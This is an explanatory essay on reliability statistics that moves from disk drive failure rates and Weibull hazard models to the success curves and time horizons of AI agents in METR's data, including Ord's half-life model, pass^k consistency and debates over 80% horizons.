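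Disk drives are a good test of this because there are many of them and their owners keep records. Schroeder and Gibson's 2007 paper *Disk failures in the real world* analysed seven sets of replacement data from supercomputing centres and internet companies. The data covered about 100,000 drives from at least four manufacturers, over periods from one month to five years.

The manufacturers' datasheets gave mean times to failure of 1,000,000 to 1,500,000 hours, equivalent to failure rates of 0.58% to 0.88% a year. But among drives less than five years old, the owners replaced an average of 3.01% a year, with rates from 0.5% to 13.5% depending on the type of drive and the site.

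Part of the gap comes from what counts as a failure. Customers often replace drives that only seem slow or suspicious, and one manufacturer told Schroeder and Gibson that it found nothing wrong with 43% of the drives it got back. But even after a 43% reduction, most of the replacement rates were more than twice the datasheet rates. The manufacturers also relied on accelerated stress tests, and a real machine room may not match the temperature, workload and handling that those tests assume.

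Schroeder and Gibson's findings about age are more damaging to the MTTF, because they concern how the failure rate changes over time. The bathtub model predicts a steady rate from the second year to the fifth. But in the supercomputing cluster with the longest records, the replacement rate nearly doubled from one year to the next early on, and in the fourth and fifth years it was seven to ten times the datasheet rate. The records show little sign of early failures, though the manufacturer or installer may have caught those before the records began.

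An industry association had already proposed replacing the single MTTF with four, for months 1–3, 4–6, 7–12 and 13–60. This would have captured early failures well, but the last figure covered everything after the first year, when Schroeder and Gibson found the largest changes.

They also measured the time between successive replacements anywhere in the cluster and found a falling hazard rate, with a κ of about 0.7. Just after a replacement, the expected wait for the next one was about four days. After ten days without a replacement, the expected wait was ten more. Individual drives can still wear out with age, because this hazard rate depends on the time since the last replacement in the cluster, not on a drive's age. Failures were bunched together, perhaps because drives in the same room share the same heat and other conditions. Storage systems that can survive the loss of one drive are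 vulnerable while they rebuild its data, which takes hours. The chance of two drives failing within an hour of each other was four times what a constant hazard rate would imply.

Newer drives seem much better. Backblaze (2026) reported a failure rate of 1.36% for 2025 across 344,196 drives. Backblaze's *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?* also plots failure rates by age at three dates.

| Year of analysis | Highest failure rate (per year) | Age at which it occurred |
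|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 13.73% | 3 years 3 months |
| 2021 | 14.24% | 7 years 9 months |
| 2025 | 4.25% | 10 years 3 months |

In 2025 the failure rate was about 1.3% in the drives' first year and stayed fairly even for most of their lives before rising steeply. That is closer to a constant hazard rate than anything Schroeder and Gibson saw, although there is still no real peak at the start.

Some of the improvement may come from changes in the fleet. In its early years Backblaze bought consumer drives and took them out of their casings, which could have damaged some of them. It now retires some drives that still work, so they leave the data before they can fail. The ten-year-old drives in the 2025 analysis are also different products from the new ones, so the curve does not follow any one model through its life. A new drive bought in 2025 may therefore not fail at the same rate as the old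 ones when it reaches their age.

### When one number is enough

A single life figure can still be enough for a user. Engineers can work out the whole curve from the MTBF if they know that the hazard rate is constant, or from the B10 life if they know κ. They also need to state the load, temperature, maintenance and definition of failure to which the figure applies.

The remaining requirement is a confidence level. Suppose the hazard rate is constant and three tests each give an estimated MTBF of 1,000 hours. The first test recorded 1 failure in 1,000 hours, the second 10 in 10,000, and the third 100 in 100,000. Their lower 90% confidence limits are about 257, 649 and 877 hours, respectively. A buyer who needs at least 600 hours should reject the evidence from the first test, despite its equal estimate. For this reason, some military requirements specify a "demonstrated" reliability, which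 is the lower confidence limit rather than the best estimate.

Engineers often lack the data to estimate more detailed figures. The National Research Council notes that a test of a military system may run each machine for only a few times its required life, and sometimes for less than that life. This is rarely enough to estimate κ well, and tests for very high reliability can take impractically long. The council therefore considers the MTBF and the simple probability of success reasonable for requirements, which officials have to write before there is anything to test. It wants engineers to check the assumption of a constant hazard rate once they have failure data, and to consider more detailed models after a system has entered service, when there may be far more data.

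## Does an AI agent have a half-life?

If an AI agent failed at a constant rate, its 50% time horizon would determine its whole success curve, just as an MTBF determines the survival curve of a machine with a constant hazard rate. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (May 2025) that this was roughly true of the agents METR had tested. He changed his mind nine months later, after looking more closely at the same kind of data.

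### A constant hazard per human minute

In Ord's model, an agent's hazard rate is the same in every minute of human time. Its probability of completing a task is then

success = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the task's human time and h is the agent's 50% horizon, which is now also its half-life. With a half-life of one hour, the agent has about a 1.15% chance of failing in each minute. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so the agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

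Under the model, an agent is less likely to finish two days' work than one because it has to succeed on both days. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work and the same chance of finishing Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both.

Ord suggested that tasks behave this way because they are chains of steps, and failing any one of them ends the attempt. An agent that gets each of N steps right with probability p, independently of the others, completes the task with probability p^N. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is 99% reliable at each step. Its chance of completing the chain drops below one half at 69 steps. If a person needs a minute for each step, that agent has a half-life of 69 minutes.

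Ord's model assumes only that the chance of success depends on the total time the steps would take a human, so the steps can differ in length. One 60-minute task is then as hard as six 10-minute tasks in a row, or a 20-minute task followed by forty 1-minute tasks.

### As good as new

An agent with a true half-life would have a constant hazard rate, so its risk of failing in the next minute would not depend on how long it had already been working. Exponential decay is the only survival curve with this property. With a half-life of one hour, an agent halfway through an hour-long task would have a 71% chance of finishing, the same as at the start of a half-hour task. Ord thought this would be a surprising property for a reasoning agent.

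An AI agent can have a 50% horizon without having a half-life. Any success curve that starts above 50% and ends below it has a 50% horizon where it crosses. That horizon is a half-life only if the whole curve follows exponential decay, with 71% success at half the horizon and 25% at twice the horizon.

Suppose another agent also has a 50% horizon of one hour, but its success follows a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6. Suppose also that this curve describes its progress through a single task. Halfway through an hour-long task, the agent has a 79% chance of finishing, compared with 63% at the start of a half-hour task. If it gets through the first hour of a very long task, it has even odds of lasting another 2 hours and 10 minutes, whereas an agent with a one-hour half-life would have even odds of lasting only one more hour.

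### Horizons at other success levels

Setting 2^(−t/h) equal to p and solving for t gives

horizon at level p = h × log₂(1/p)

| Success level | Horizon as a share of the half-life | If the half-life is one hour | Delay behind the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 19 minutes | about 1 year |
| 90% | 0.15 | 9 minutes | about 2 years |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 52 seconds | about 4 years |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 5 seconds | about 6 years |

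The last column gives Ord's rough estimates of the delay between the 50% horizon reaching a given length and the stricter horizon reaching the same length. He assumes that horizons double every seven months, the rate METR had measured at the time.

Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues had found it to be a sixth to a quarter as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, Ord predicted an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15. He considered the difference within the margin of error, which is fair for a single agent.

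But the other agents departed from a constant hazard in the same direction. The forum post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* lists the slopes that METR's code produced for 14 AI agents, which range from 0.71 to 1.13. A logistic curve needs a slope of about 1.22 to put the 80% horizon where a constant hazard puts it, so all 14 curves were too shallow. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agents attempted largely the same tasks and an oddity in those tasks would affect them all. METR also discovered in 2026 that a mistake in its fitting procedure had made every curve slightly shallower than it should have been.

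### How well Ord thought it fitted

Ord drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents. The fit varied by agent, but overall he judged it about as good as that of METR's logistic curves. He preferred the exponential because it is the simplest survival curve and has one number to fit instead of two. He ran no formal statistical test, called the results "merely suggestive", and did not claim that the hazard rate was exactly constant. In a forum reply, he called his model a first-order approximation and a null hypothesis that he expected another model to outperform eventually.

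Ord had already noticed that people did not fit the constant-hazard model. METR's human contractors succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they should have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing earlier mistakes. But the curve also mixed people of different ability, and a mixture of exponential curves falls more slowly than any single one. Kwa and colleagues also warn against comparing the human curve directly with the agents' curves, because of how they paid the contractors.

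### Is a task a chain of steps?

Even a very good exponential fit would not show that tasks are chains, because quite different mechanisms produce similar curves. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes a mechanism in which only the hardest step matters. A longer task has more steps, so it is more likely to include an especially hard one. In the post's toy version, the task gets a number of random draws proportional to its length, the agent gets a fixed number, and the agent succeeds if the highest draw is its own. This gives METR's logistic curve with a β of exactly 1.

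An agent like this has no half-life. At twice its 50% horizon it succeeds a third of the time, compared with a quarter under a constant hazard. Its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, which is somewhat closer to METR's results than the ratio of a third in Ord's model. According to the post, the remaining difference comes from errors in the human times, which flatten the curve. Both explanations are incomplete, according to the post, because the chain leaves out agents' ability to recover from small errors, and agents can fail at steps easier than the hardest one.

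*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined individual steps, using language models to judge where runs first went wrong. In about 30% of the runs with a mistake, the agent still solved the task. Mistakes also came in clusters. In software engineering, agents made a mistake on 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong step, compared with 3.0% of steps that followed a correct one. Some of this clustering may occur only because agents make mistakes throughout hard tasks, but there would be none if every step had the same, independent chance of failure.

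Recovery from mistakes is easier to reconcile with a half-life than clustering of mistakes is. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps and always has a 30% chance of repairing it immediately, its hazard is 0.7% per step and its success curve is still exponential. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful null model that nobody has confirmed as a law.

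An agent might also need a different half-life for each kind of work. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours. The average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. The score includes partial credit, so it isn't a success rate, but a single failure rate per minute of human working time still can't easily explain both results.

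### Hamilton's Weibull curves

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with Weibull curves. With the 50% horizon h in place of a part's median life, the formula is

success = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

which is Ord's formula when κ is 1. As with machine parts, a κ below 1 means a falling hazard rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gives Hamilton's estimates as 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), describes the models as clustering around 0.6, all of them below 1.

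These values would explain the gap that a constant hazard could not. On a Weibull curve with a 50% horizon of h, the 80% horizon is h × 0.32^(1/κ), which is a quarter of h if κ is 0.82 and a sixth of h if κ is 0.63.

Hamilton found no clear relation between κ and the strength of a model. As models improved, the curve's time scale grew but its shape stayed much the same. When only the time scale grows, the horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor. This fits METR's original finding that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204.

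Ord argued in his first essay that dividing the hazard rate by some factor at all times would multiply every horizon by that factor, whatever the shape of the curve. This holds only for a constant hazard. On a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6, halving the hazard rate throughout makes every horizon 3.2 times as long.

According to Ord, Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fitted about equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead. They also performed similarly on held-back tasks in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The table shows why it is hard to choose between them, as all four of its imaginary curves have a 50% horizon of one hour.

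| Human time | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Logistic, β = 0.9 | Weibull, κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 86% | 90% | 76% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 78% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 22% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 13% | 22% |

The second and third columns of percentages are never more than about four points apart in this range, while the constant hazard gives much lower success on long tasks. (At 99% success, the Weibull and logistic horizons are far apart.)

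### Ord changes his mind

Hamilton's results convinced Ord that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate", because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. He did not rely on the better fit alone, since a curve with an extra parameter can always fit at least as well as the simpler curve it includes.

The table shows that agents succeed less often on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon, and more often on longer ones, than they would under a constant hazard. A lower κ is therefore neither good nor bad in itself. With the human value of 0.37, a worker with the same one-hour horizon would fail about a quarter of five-minute tasks but complete more than a fifth of eight-hour ones.

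The agreement between models deserves less weight than Ord gave it because, as with the 14 slopes, the models share tasks and the errors in those tasks' human times. These errors flatten a Weibull curve as well as a logistic one, which lowers κ. METR tried to correct for them by simulation. For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction reduced the ratio of the Weibull curve's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon from about 10 to 5.5, equivalent to raising κ from about 0.5 to 0.66. METR considers the size of this correction very uncertain, but it would have to be much larger to bring κ up to 1.

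The plateau that Nguyen and Fithian found is also hard to reconcile with a constant hazard. Under a constant hazard, a 30-minute task should expose an agent to ten times as much risk as a 3-minute task, yet tasks in that range are almost equally hard for agents. The Weibull curve has no plateau either, so its κ summarizes an uneven pattern.

Ord's new title describes the hazard as declining "as a task goes on", which the data don't establish. The fits compare tasks of different lengths, and Zhao shows that κ can be below 1 across tasks even if the hazard is constant or rising within each one.

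### The puzzle of Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did not behave as Ord expected. According to METR's announcement, quoted in the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, its 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes was the longest METR had published, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes. With a constant hazard, Opus 4.5 should have had an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes.

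A low κ would explain the large gap. Ord had seen Hamilton's preliminary results before METR added Opus 4.5 to the data, and he was "quite sure" that its κ would be close to the human value. Instead, Hamilton's fit gave Opus 4.5 a κ similar to other models' and a time scale similar to the human one. Ord was puzzled, and suggested that there was too little data to say much about any single model.

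The details support him. METR's 95% confidence interval for the model's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A commenter on the forum post noted that Opus 4.5 had solved about a quarter of the tasks between two and four hours long but about half of those between four and sixteen hours, which no curve that only falls with task length can match. The commenter also suggested that failures on tasks shorter than a minute had held down Opus 4.5's 80% horizon. Such failures had also made METR's logistic curve for Opus 4.6 shallower, so the gap that puzzled Ord may have come partly from METR's choice of curve. Hamilton's κ came from a different curve.

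## When an agent succeeds half the time, is it always on the same tasks?

On tasks as long as its 50% horizon, an agent might have an even chance of solving each one, or it might always solve half of them and never solve the other half. METR's fit gives the same horizon in both cases, because a success curve shows only the average over tasks of each length. Running the agent several times on each task distinguishes the two cases.

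| | Every task is a coin flip | Half always succeed, half always fail |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| At least one of three succeeds | 87.5% | 50% |
| All three succeed | 12.5% | 50% |
| The three have mixed results | 75% | 0% |
| A second attempt succeeds, given that the first did | 50% | 100% |

If a program can check the work, the coin-flip agent's owner can let it retry until it passes. This takes two attempts on average, and ten attempts are enough for 99.9% of tasks. Retrying doesn't help the other agent, which fails the same tasks every time, so its owner should give a failed task to a person or a different model straight away.

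Without such a check, the owner might run the agent twice and compare the answers. On half of the tasks, the coin-flip agent succeeds once and fails once, so the answers differ and the owner can see that one of them is wrong. The other agent either succeeds both times or fails both times. If it makes the same mistake each time it fails, its two wrong answers match and the owner gets no warning.

The always-or-never agent is better for a weekly job. If it does the job correctly once, it will do so every time, so one careful inspection is enough. The coin-flip agent still has a 50% chance of succeeding next week, however well it did this week.

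Real agents can be anywhere between these extremes. Let pᵢ be an agent's chance of success on task i, and let m be the average of pᵢ over tasks of one length. The probability that two attempts at a random task both succeed is the average of pᵢ², which equals m² plus the variance of pᵢ. When m is one half, this probability can be anywhere from 25% to 50%. Dividing the variance by its largest possible value, m(1 − m), gives the correlation ρ between attempts at the same task, which is 0 for the coin-flip agent and 1 for the always-or-never agent.

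### What repeated runs show

METR runs each agent several times on each task, so its data can show whether an agent succeeds on the same tasks each time. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

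If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task in the mixed third, it would succeed at least once in three attempts on 62.5% of all the tasks, and all three times on 37.5%. The correlation ρ would be two-thirds, so GPT-5 was closer to always succeeding or always failing on a given task than to having an even chance on every task.

Chance can't explain that much agreement. Six flips of a fair coin all come out the same way only 3% of the time. But "every time" here means in only a handful of runs. An agent with a 90% chance of succeeding at a task has a 53% chance of succeeding in all six runs, so GPT-5 would probably fail now and then on some of the tasks it appeared to have mastered.

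Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 agents and 228 tasks in METR's newer data. In 83% of cases, an agent's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. They calculated that this would happen in about 60% of cases if every run were independent and an agent had the same chance of success on all tasks of equal length. Even that figure is high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given agent.

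Some tasks are harder for every agent than their length suggests, while others are unusually easy or hard for a particular agent. Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model accounts for both by giving each task a difficulty shared by all agents and adding a correlation between one agent's runs on the same task.

Runs might also agree because something, such as a computer fault, affected every run launched together. Zhao tested this by comparing pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches. In the newer data, the extra correlation within batches was −0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.09. This shows no sign of a batch effect, but the test is weak. In simulations with a true extra correlation of 0.1, it detected the effect at most 13% of the time.

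Because runs on the same task agree so often, repeating a task adds little to what METR knows about an agent's average success. By a standard formula, n runs on one task give as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) runs on separate tasks, where ρ is the correlation between runs on the same task. If ρ is two-thirds, six runs are equivalent to about 1.4 runs on separate tasks, and no number of runs is equivalent to more than 1.5. Nguyen and Fithian's model therefore gives each run less weight when an agent has many runs on the same task. METR accounts for the agreement in its confidence intervals by resampling families of tasks, then tasks, then runs.

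METR also tried a fit in which an agent's attempts at the same task share one chance of success, but it set the correlation at only 0.1. The thirds reported for GPT-5 suggest a much larger correlation, so this fit probably understates the effect.

The horizon also depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite. METR lists six of its published tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 did not solve every time. Opus 4.5 never solved three of them and solved the others in 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs. Its successor, Opus 4.6, never solved one of the six, solved two in more than 80% of runs and solved three every time. The three it always solved include one that Opus 4.5 never solved, which involves training a small chat model.

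When METR removed all the published tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. METR attributes the drop to Opus 4.6 being unusually good at tasks that involve optimizing something, and to the large effect that a few tasks can have on a horizon. Running the agents more often on the same tasks would not have made the horizon less sensitive to which tasks were included.

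### Succeeding every time

Benchmarks report repeated attempts at a task with two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Pass@k is the right measure if someone can pick out a correct attempt and discard the rest, and pass^k is the right one if every attempt has consequences.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces pass^k to tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. At the end of each conversation, a program checks whether the database is in the correct state. The customer may word the same request differently each time, but the correct state doesn't change. A company that lets an agent issue refunds needs it to get them right for every customer, so one success in several attempts is not enough.

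If an agent succeeds c times in n attempts at a task, the usual estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts. Of the 70 possible sets of four attempts, 15 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 21%. The estimate of pass@4 is 100%, because every set of four contains at least one success. The formula assumes that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. If the agent edits a database, somebody has to reset it between attempts.

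A benchmark then averages these estimates over its tasks. Raising the overall success rate to the power k is not a safe shortcut, because it assumes that every task has the same success rate. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) points out that when tasks differ, pass^k is at least as high as this assumption implies, and pass@k is at most as high. The paper suggests using the gap as a quick test for anything that attempts have in common, such as task difficulty or the prompt template.

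*E-Bench* (2026) tests agents that use software tools over many steps, and it has enough data for this comparison. Its strongest agent, Kimi-K3, succeeded in 73.8% of single attempts. The middle column below shows Kimi-K3's results over three attempts, and the outer columns show the results that the two extremes would produce with the same average.

| | Same chance on every task | Kimi-K3 | Always or never |
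|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of three succeeds | 98% | 88% | 74% |
| All three succeed | 40% | 59% | 74% |
| Mixed results | 58% | 29% | 0% |

*E-Bench* treats the drop from 88% to 59% as a sign of unreliability. This is fair because its tasks involve changing a working product's data and give no credit for partly correct changes. But Kimi-K3 is much more consistent than its average alone suggests. Its correlation ρ is about 0.5, not far below the rough figure for GPT-5. Many of its failures are on tasks that it rarely or never solves, and retrying won't help with those.

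Princeton's reliability tracker also reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model it covers. It finds that agents take similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order, and that the computing power they use varies a lot. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

Models can answer even easy questions inconsistently. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions that a model gets right every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best score, 92.4%, went to a rival company's model.

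Consistency can also be expressed as a time horizon. Merlet Echavarría (2026) fitted pass^4 curves to METR's data to find the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four attempts. Zhao reports that this horizon was shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon by a factor of 2.33 on average on METR's original suite and 2.39 on the newer one. An agent with a two-hour 50% horizon would therefore have a four-out-of-four horizon of about 50 minutes.

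This factor is also between the two extremes. If agents always or never solved each task, the two horizons would be equal. If an agent had the same chance on all tasks of equal length, it would need an 84% success rate to have an even chance of four successes in a row. On a logistic curve with a β of 0.9, that would make the four-out-of-four horizon 6.4 times shorter, or about 19 minutes for the same agent. (Zhao uses the agreement between runs to estimate how the hazard changes within a task, but this requires further assumptions.)

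### Typical tasks and random tasks

The variation between tasks of equal length also led to a dispute about METR's 80% horizons. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) refitted the data with a model that lets each task be harder or easier than its human time suggests. Moss then calculated the 80% horizon both for a typical task, meaning one of average difficulty for its length, and for a task picked at random from all those of that length. Moss calls the second version "marginal".

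An imaginary agent shows why these differ. Suppose it has a 50% chance of succeeding at a typical one-hour task, and its success rate on typical tasks follows a logistic curve with a β of 2. At every length, a third of the tasks are typical, a third are as easy for the agent as typical tasks a tenth as long, and a third are as hard as typical tasks ten times as long.

| Human time | Easy task | Typical task | Hard task | Random task |
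|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 100% | 99% | 42% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 100% | 80% | 4% | 61% |
| 1 hour | 99% | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 96% | 20% | 0% | 39% |

At one hour, the easy and hard tasks cancel out, so the 50% horizon is the same for a typical task and a random one. At 30 minutes, hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it, because an easy task can raise the rate from 80% to 100% at most, while a hard one can lower it almost to zero. The agent's 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes for a typical task but only 7 minutes for a random one.

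In METR's data, Moss found a much larger difference. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 21.1 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for a random one, compared with METR's published estimate of about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long for predicting success on a random task. The best models would then have an 80% horizon of only about 6 minutes. Moss thought this sounded rather short but was willing to believe it, because models often need a few rounds of correction to get the details right.

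The difference has less effect on forecasts, since it shortens the horizons of all models by a similar factor. In Moss's projections, models reach an 80% horizon of one month 11 to 20 months later if random tasks are used instead of typical ones, depending on the assumed growth curve.

Moss originally described METR's figures as horizons for typical tasks. Thomas Kwa, first author on METR's original paper, replied in the comments that they were closer to horizons for random tasks. METR fits its curve to all runs on all tasks, so the data for tasks of about an hour include easy, typical and hard ones. METR doesn't calculate the average difficulty of tasks of a given length, so it can't identify a typical one.

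Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, made the same point in more general terms. A model that gives each task its own difficulty must average over those difficulties to predict success on a random task. METR's model has no separate difficulty for each task, so the spread between tasks makes its slope shallower.

The imaginary agent's curve for typical tasks has a β of 2, but a logistic curve with a β of 0.65 matches the whole "random task" column to the nearest percentage point. The match can be less close at other lengths, such as one minute, where the agent succeeds 99% of the time on average but the fitted curve gives 93%.

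After this exchange, Moss accepted that METR's figures did not describe typical tasks, but still doubted that they could be read as figures for random tasks, because METR never explicitly averages over the differences in difficulty. Barry replied that they were still closer to random-task figures.

It was still unclear why Moss's random-task horizons were so short. For the last model in Moss's data, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was about 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for a random one. METR's figure was by then 42 minutes. Barry's similar statistical model also averaged over tasks, but its 80% horizons for the best recent AI models were about twice as long as METR's.

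Barry's best guess was that the difference came from tasks nobody had timed. Estimates of human time can be badly wrong, and a two-hour task will look unusually hard if METR has recorded it as 30 minutes. Moss's model uses a single measure of spread for all tasks, so it counts these errors as differences in difficulty. Barry treated timed and estimated tasks separately and calculated horizons only for the timed ones. METR later found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true time.

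Moss thought this explanation plausible. Moss also said that a proper answer would need a model of the human times, and that with so little public data the results would depend mostly on the modeller's prior assumptions. Moss thought this was already true of 80% horizons in general.

Nguyen and Fithian's later work gives some support to Kwa and Barry. Their fuller model gives each task its own difficulty and explicitly averages over the spread, as Moss wanted. For the strongest agents, its success curves nearly matched those from a plain logistic fit. If failing to average were enough to cause a tenfold error in the 80% horizon, the curves should have differed much more. Moss's distinction is sound, but METR's figures are probably not ten times too long.

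The most useful figure depends on how well people know the length of their tasks. Barry's 80% horizons are for tasks that somebody has already timed. A manager who gives an agent new work can usually only guess how long it would take a person, and errors in that guess add to the risk, so Barry's longer horizons would be too optimistic for that manager.

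## Does the success curve show how failure builds up inside a task?

If tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, as repeated runs suggest, the success curve can fall slowly even when the hazard inside each task is constant or rising. So Hamilton's fits, which gave values of κ below 1, don't establish Ord's conclusion that an agent's hazard rate falls as it works through a task.

### Fragile bulbs and old jets

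Suppose a building has 1,000 fragile light bulbs and 1,000 sturdy ones, and each bulb's risk of failing never changes. Each month, half of the remaining fragile bulbs and a tenth of the remaining sturdy ones fail.

| Months of use | Fragile bulbs left | Sturdy bulbs left | Share of all bulbs failing in the next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 30% |
| 1 | 500 | 900 | 24% |
| 2 | 250 | 810 | 19% |
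| 4 | 63 | 656 | 13% |
| 6 | 16 | 531 | 11% |

The overall failure rate falls because the fragile bulbs fail first and the sturdy ones remain, but a caretaker who couldn't tell the two types apart might think that bulbs get tougher with use. That rate can fall even while every bulb is deteriorating. If each type's monthly risk rose by one percentage point every month, the overall rate would still drop from 30% to about 17% over the first five months.

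The classic real case is Proschan's 1963 paper on air conditioning failures in Boeing 720 jets, *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (reprinted in 2000). In the pooled records of the fleet, a unit seemed less likely to fail the longer it had run since its last failure. When Proschan looked at each plane separately, its failures fitted a constant hazard rate, but the rate differed from plane to plane. He explained the pooled pattern with a theorem that a mixture of units with constant or falling hazard rates can never have a rising hazard rate, and that if the constant rates differ, the mixture's rate falls.

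*On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (Lindqvist, 2006) describes the tests behind this. Proschan found no significant trend within the 17 planes in his data. If every plane had shared one constant hazard rate, the probability of a pooled pattern as strong as the one he saw would have been only 0.007. Lindqvist also fitted a more flexible model to the same data and confirmed that the planes differed, with failure rates that typically varied by about a third from the average. In that model, failure rates also rose slightly with age, by 12% for each doubling of a unit's age. So equipment that had seemed to improve with time since its last failure was, if anything, slowly getting worse as it aged.

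Proschan could tell the planes apart because mechanics repaired the units, which then failed again. A bulb fails only once, and Lindqvist notes that one failure per unit is generally not enough to identify hidden differences between units. Running an AI agent repeatedly on the same task can reveal differences between tasks, just as repeated failures on the same plane revealed differences between planes.

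### What a single curve leaves open

Ord had mentioned this problem in his first essay. He wrote that some tasks might be easier per minute than others, in which case the hazard could be constant within each task and still appear to decline when averaged across tasks.

Zhao worked out how much the curve leaves open. In Zhao's model, each task has a hidden difficulty Z that multiplies its hazard from beginning to end. The agent's chance of completing a task with human time t is

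success on one task = exp(−Z(t/s)^k)

where s sets the time scale and k is the within-task shape. As with κ, values below 1 mean a falling hazard and values above 1 a rising one. (This k is unrelated to the number of attempts in pass^k.) The success curve is the average of this formula over all difficulties, and Zhao assumes that long tasks have the same spread of difficulties as short ones.

In this model, averaging over difficulties can make a curve shallower but never steeper, so the slope β of a logistic success curve is only a lower limit on k. If β is below 1, tasks with falling, constant or rising hazards can all produce exactly the same curve. If β is 1, the hazard must be constant or rising, and if β is above 1, it must be rising.

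Readers can check which case applies by comparing the published 80% and 50% horizons, because β is at most 1 when the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizons, so their curves were compatible with a constant or a rising hazard inside tasks.

The same limit applies to Hamilton's Weibull fits. A κ of 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6, which doesn't establish that the hazard falls. Zhao simulated an agent with a constant hazard in every task, but with tasks of widely varying difficulty, and a Weibull curve fitted to the results had a κ of 0.53.

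One objection is that the required variation is extreme, because a constant hazard can produce a logistic curve with a β below 1 only if the average of Z over all tasks is infinite. An infinite average mostly means that some tasks are practically impossible for the agent. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, so very hard tasks do exist.

### What a second run adds

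Running each task twice can distinguish these explanations. If the hazard rises inside tasks, each task has a steep curve, with near-certain success at short lengths and near-certain failure at long ones. The average can then be shallow only if tasks differ greatly in difficulty, so two runs of the same task will usually both succeed or both fail. If the hazard falls inside tasks, each task's curve is shallow, and smaller differences in difficulty are enough to explain the average. It will then be more common for one run to succeed and the other to fail.

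If two runs of a task are independent, the chance that both succeed is the square of the chance that one does, or exp(−2Z(t/s)^k). A single run has the same chance of success on a task of the same difficulty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. On an axis that counts doublings of human time, the curve for two successes is therefore the ordinary success curve shifted 1/k doublings towards shorter tasks. With a constant hazard (k = 1), the shift is one doubling, because doing a task twice is then exactly as risky as doing a task twice as long.

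The table shows an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.8. The second column is the same however failure builds up inside the tasks.

| Human time | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed: falling hazard (k = 0.8) | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Rising hazard (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
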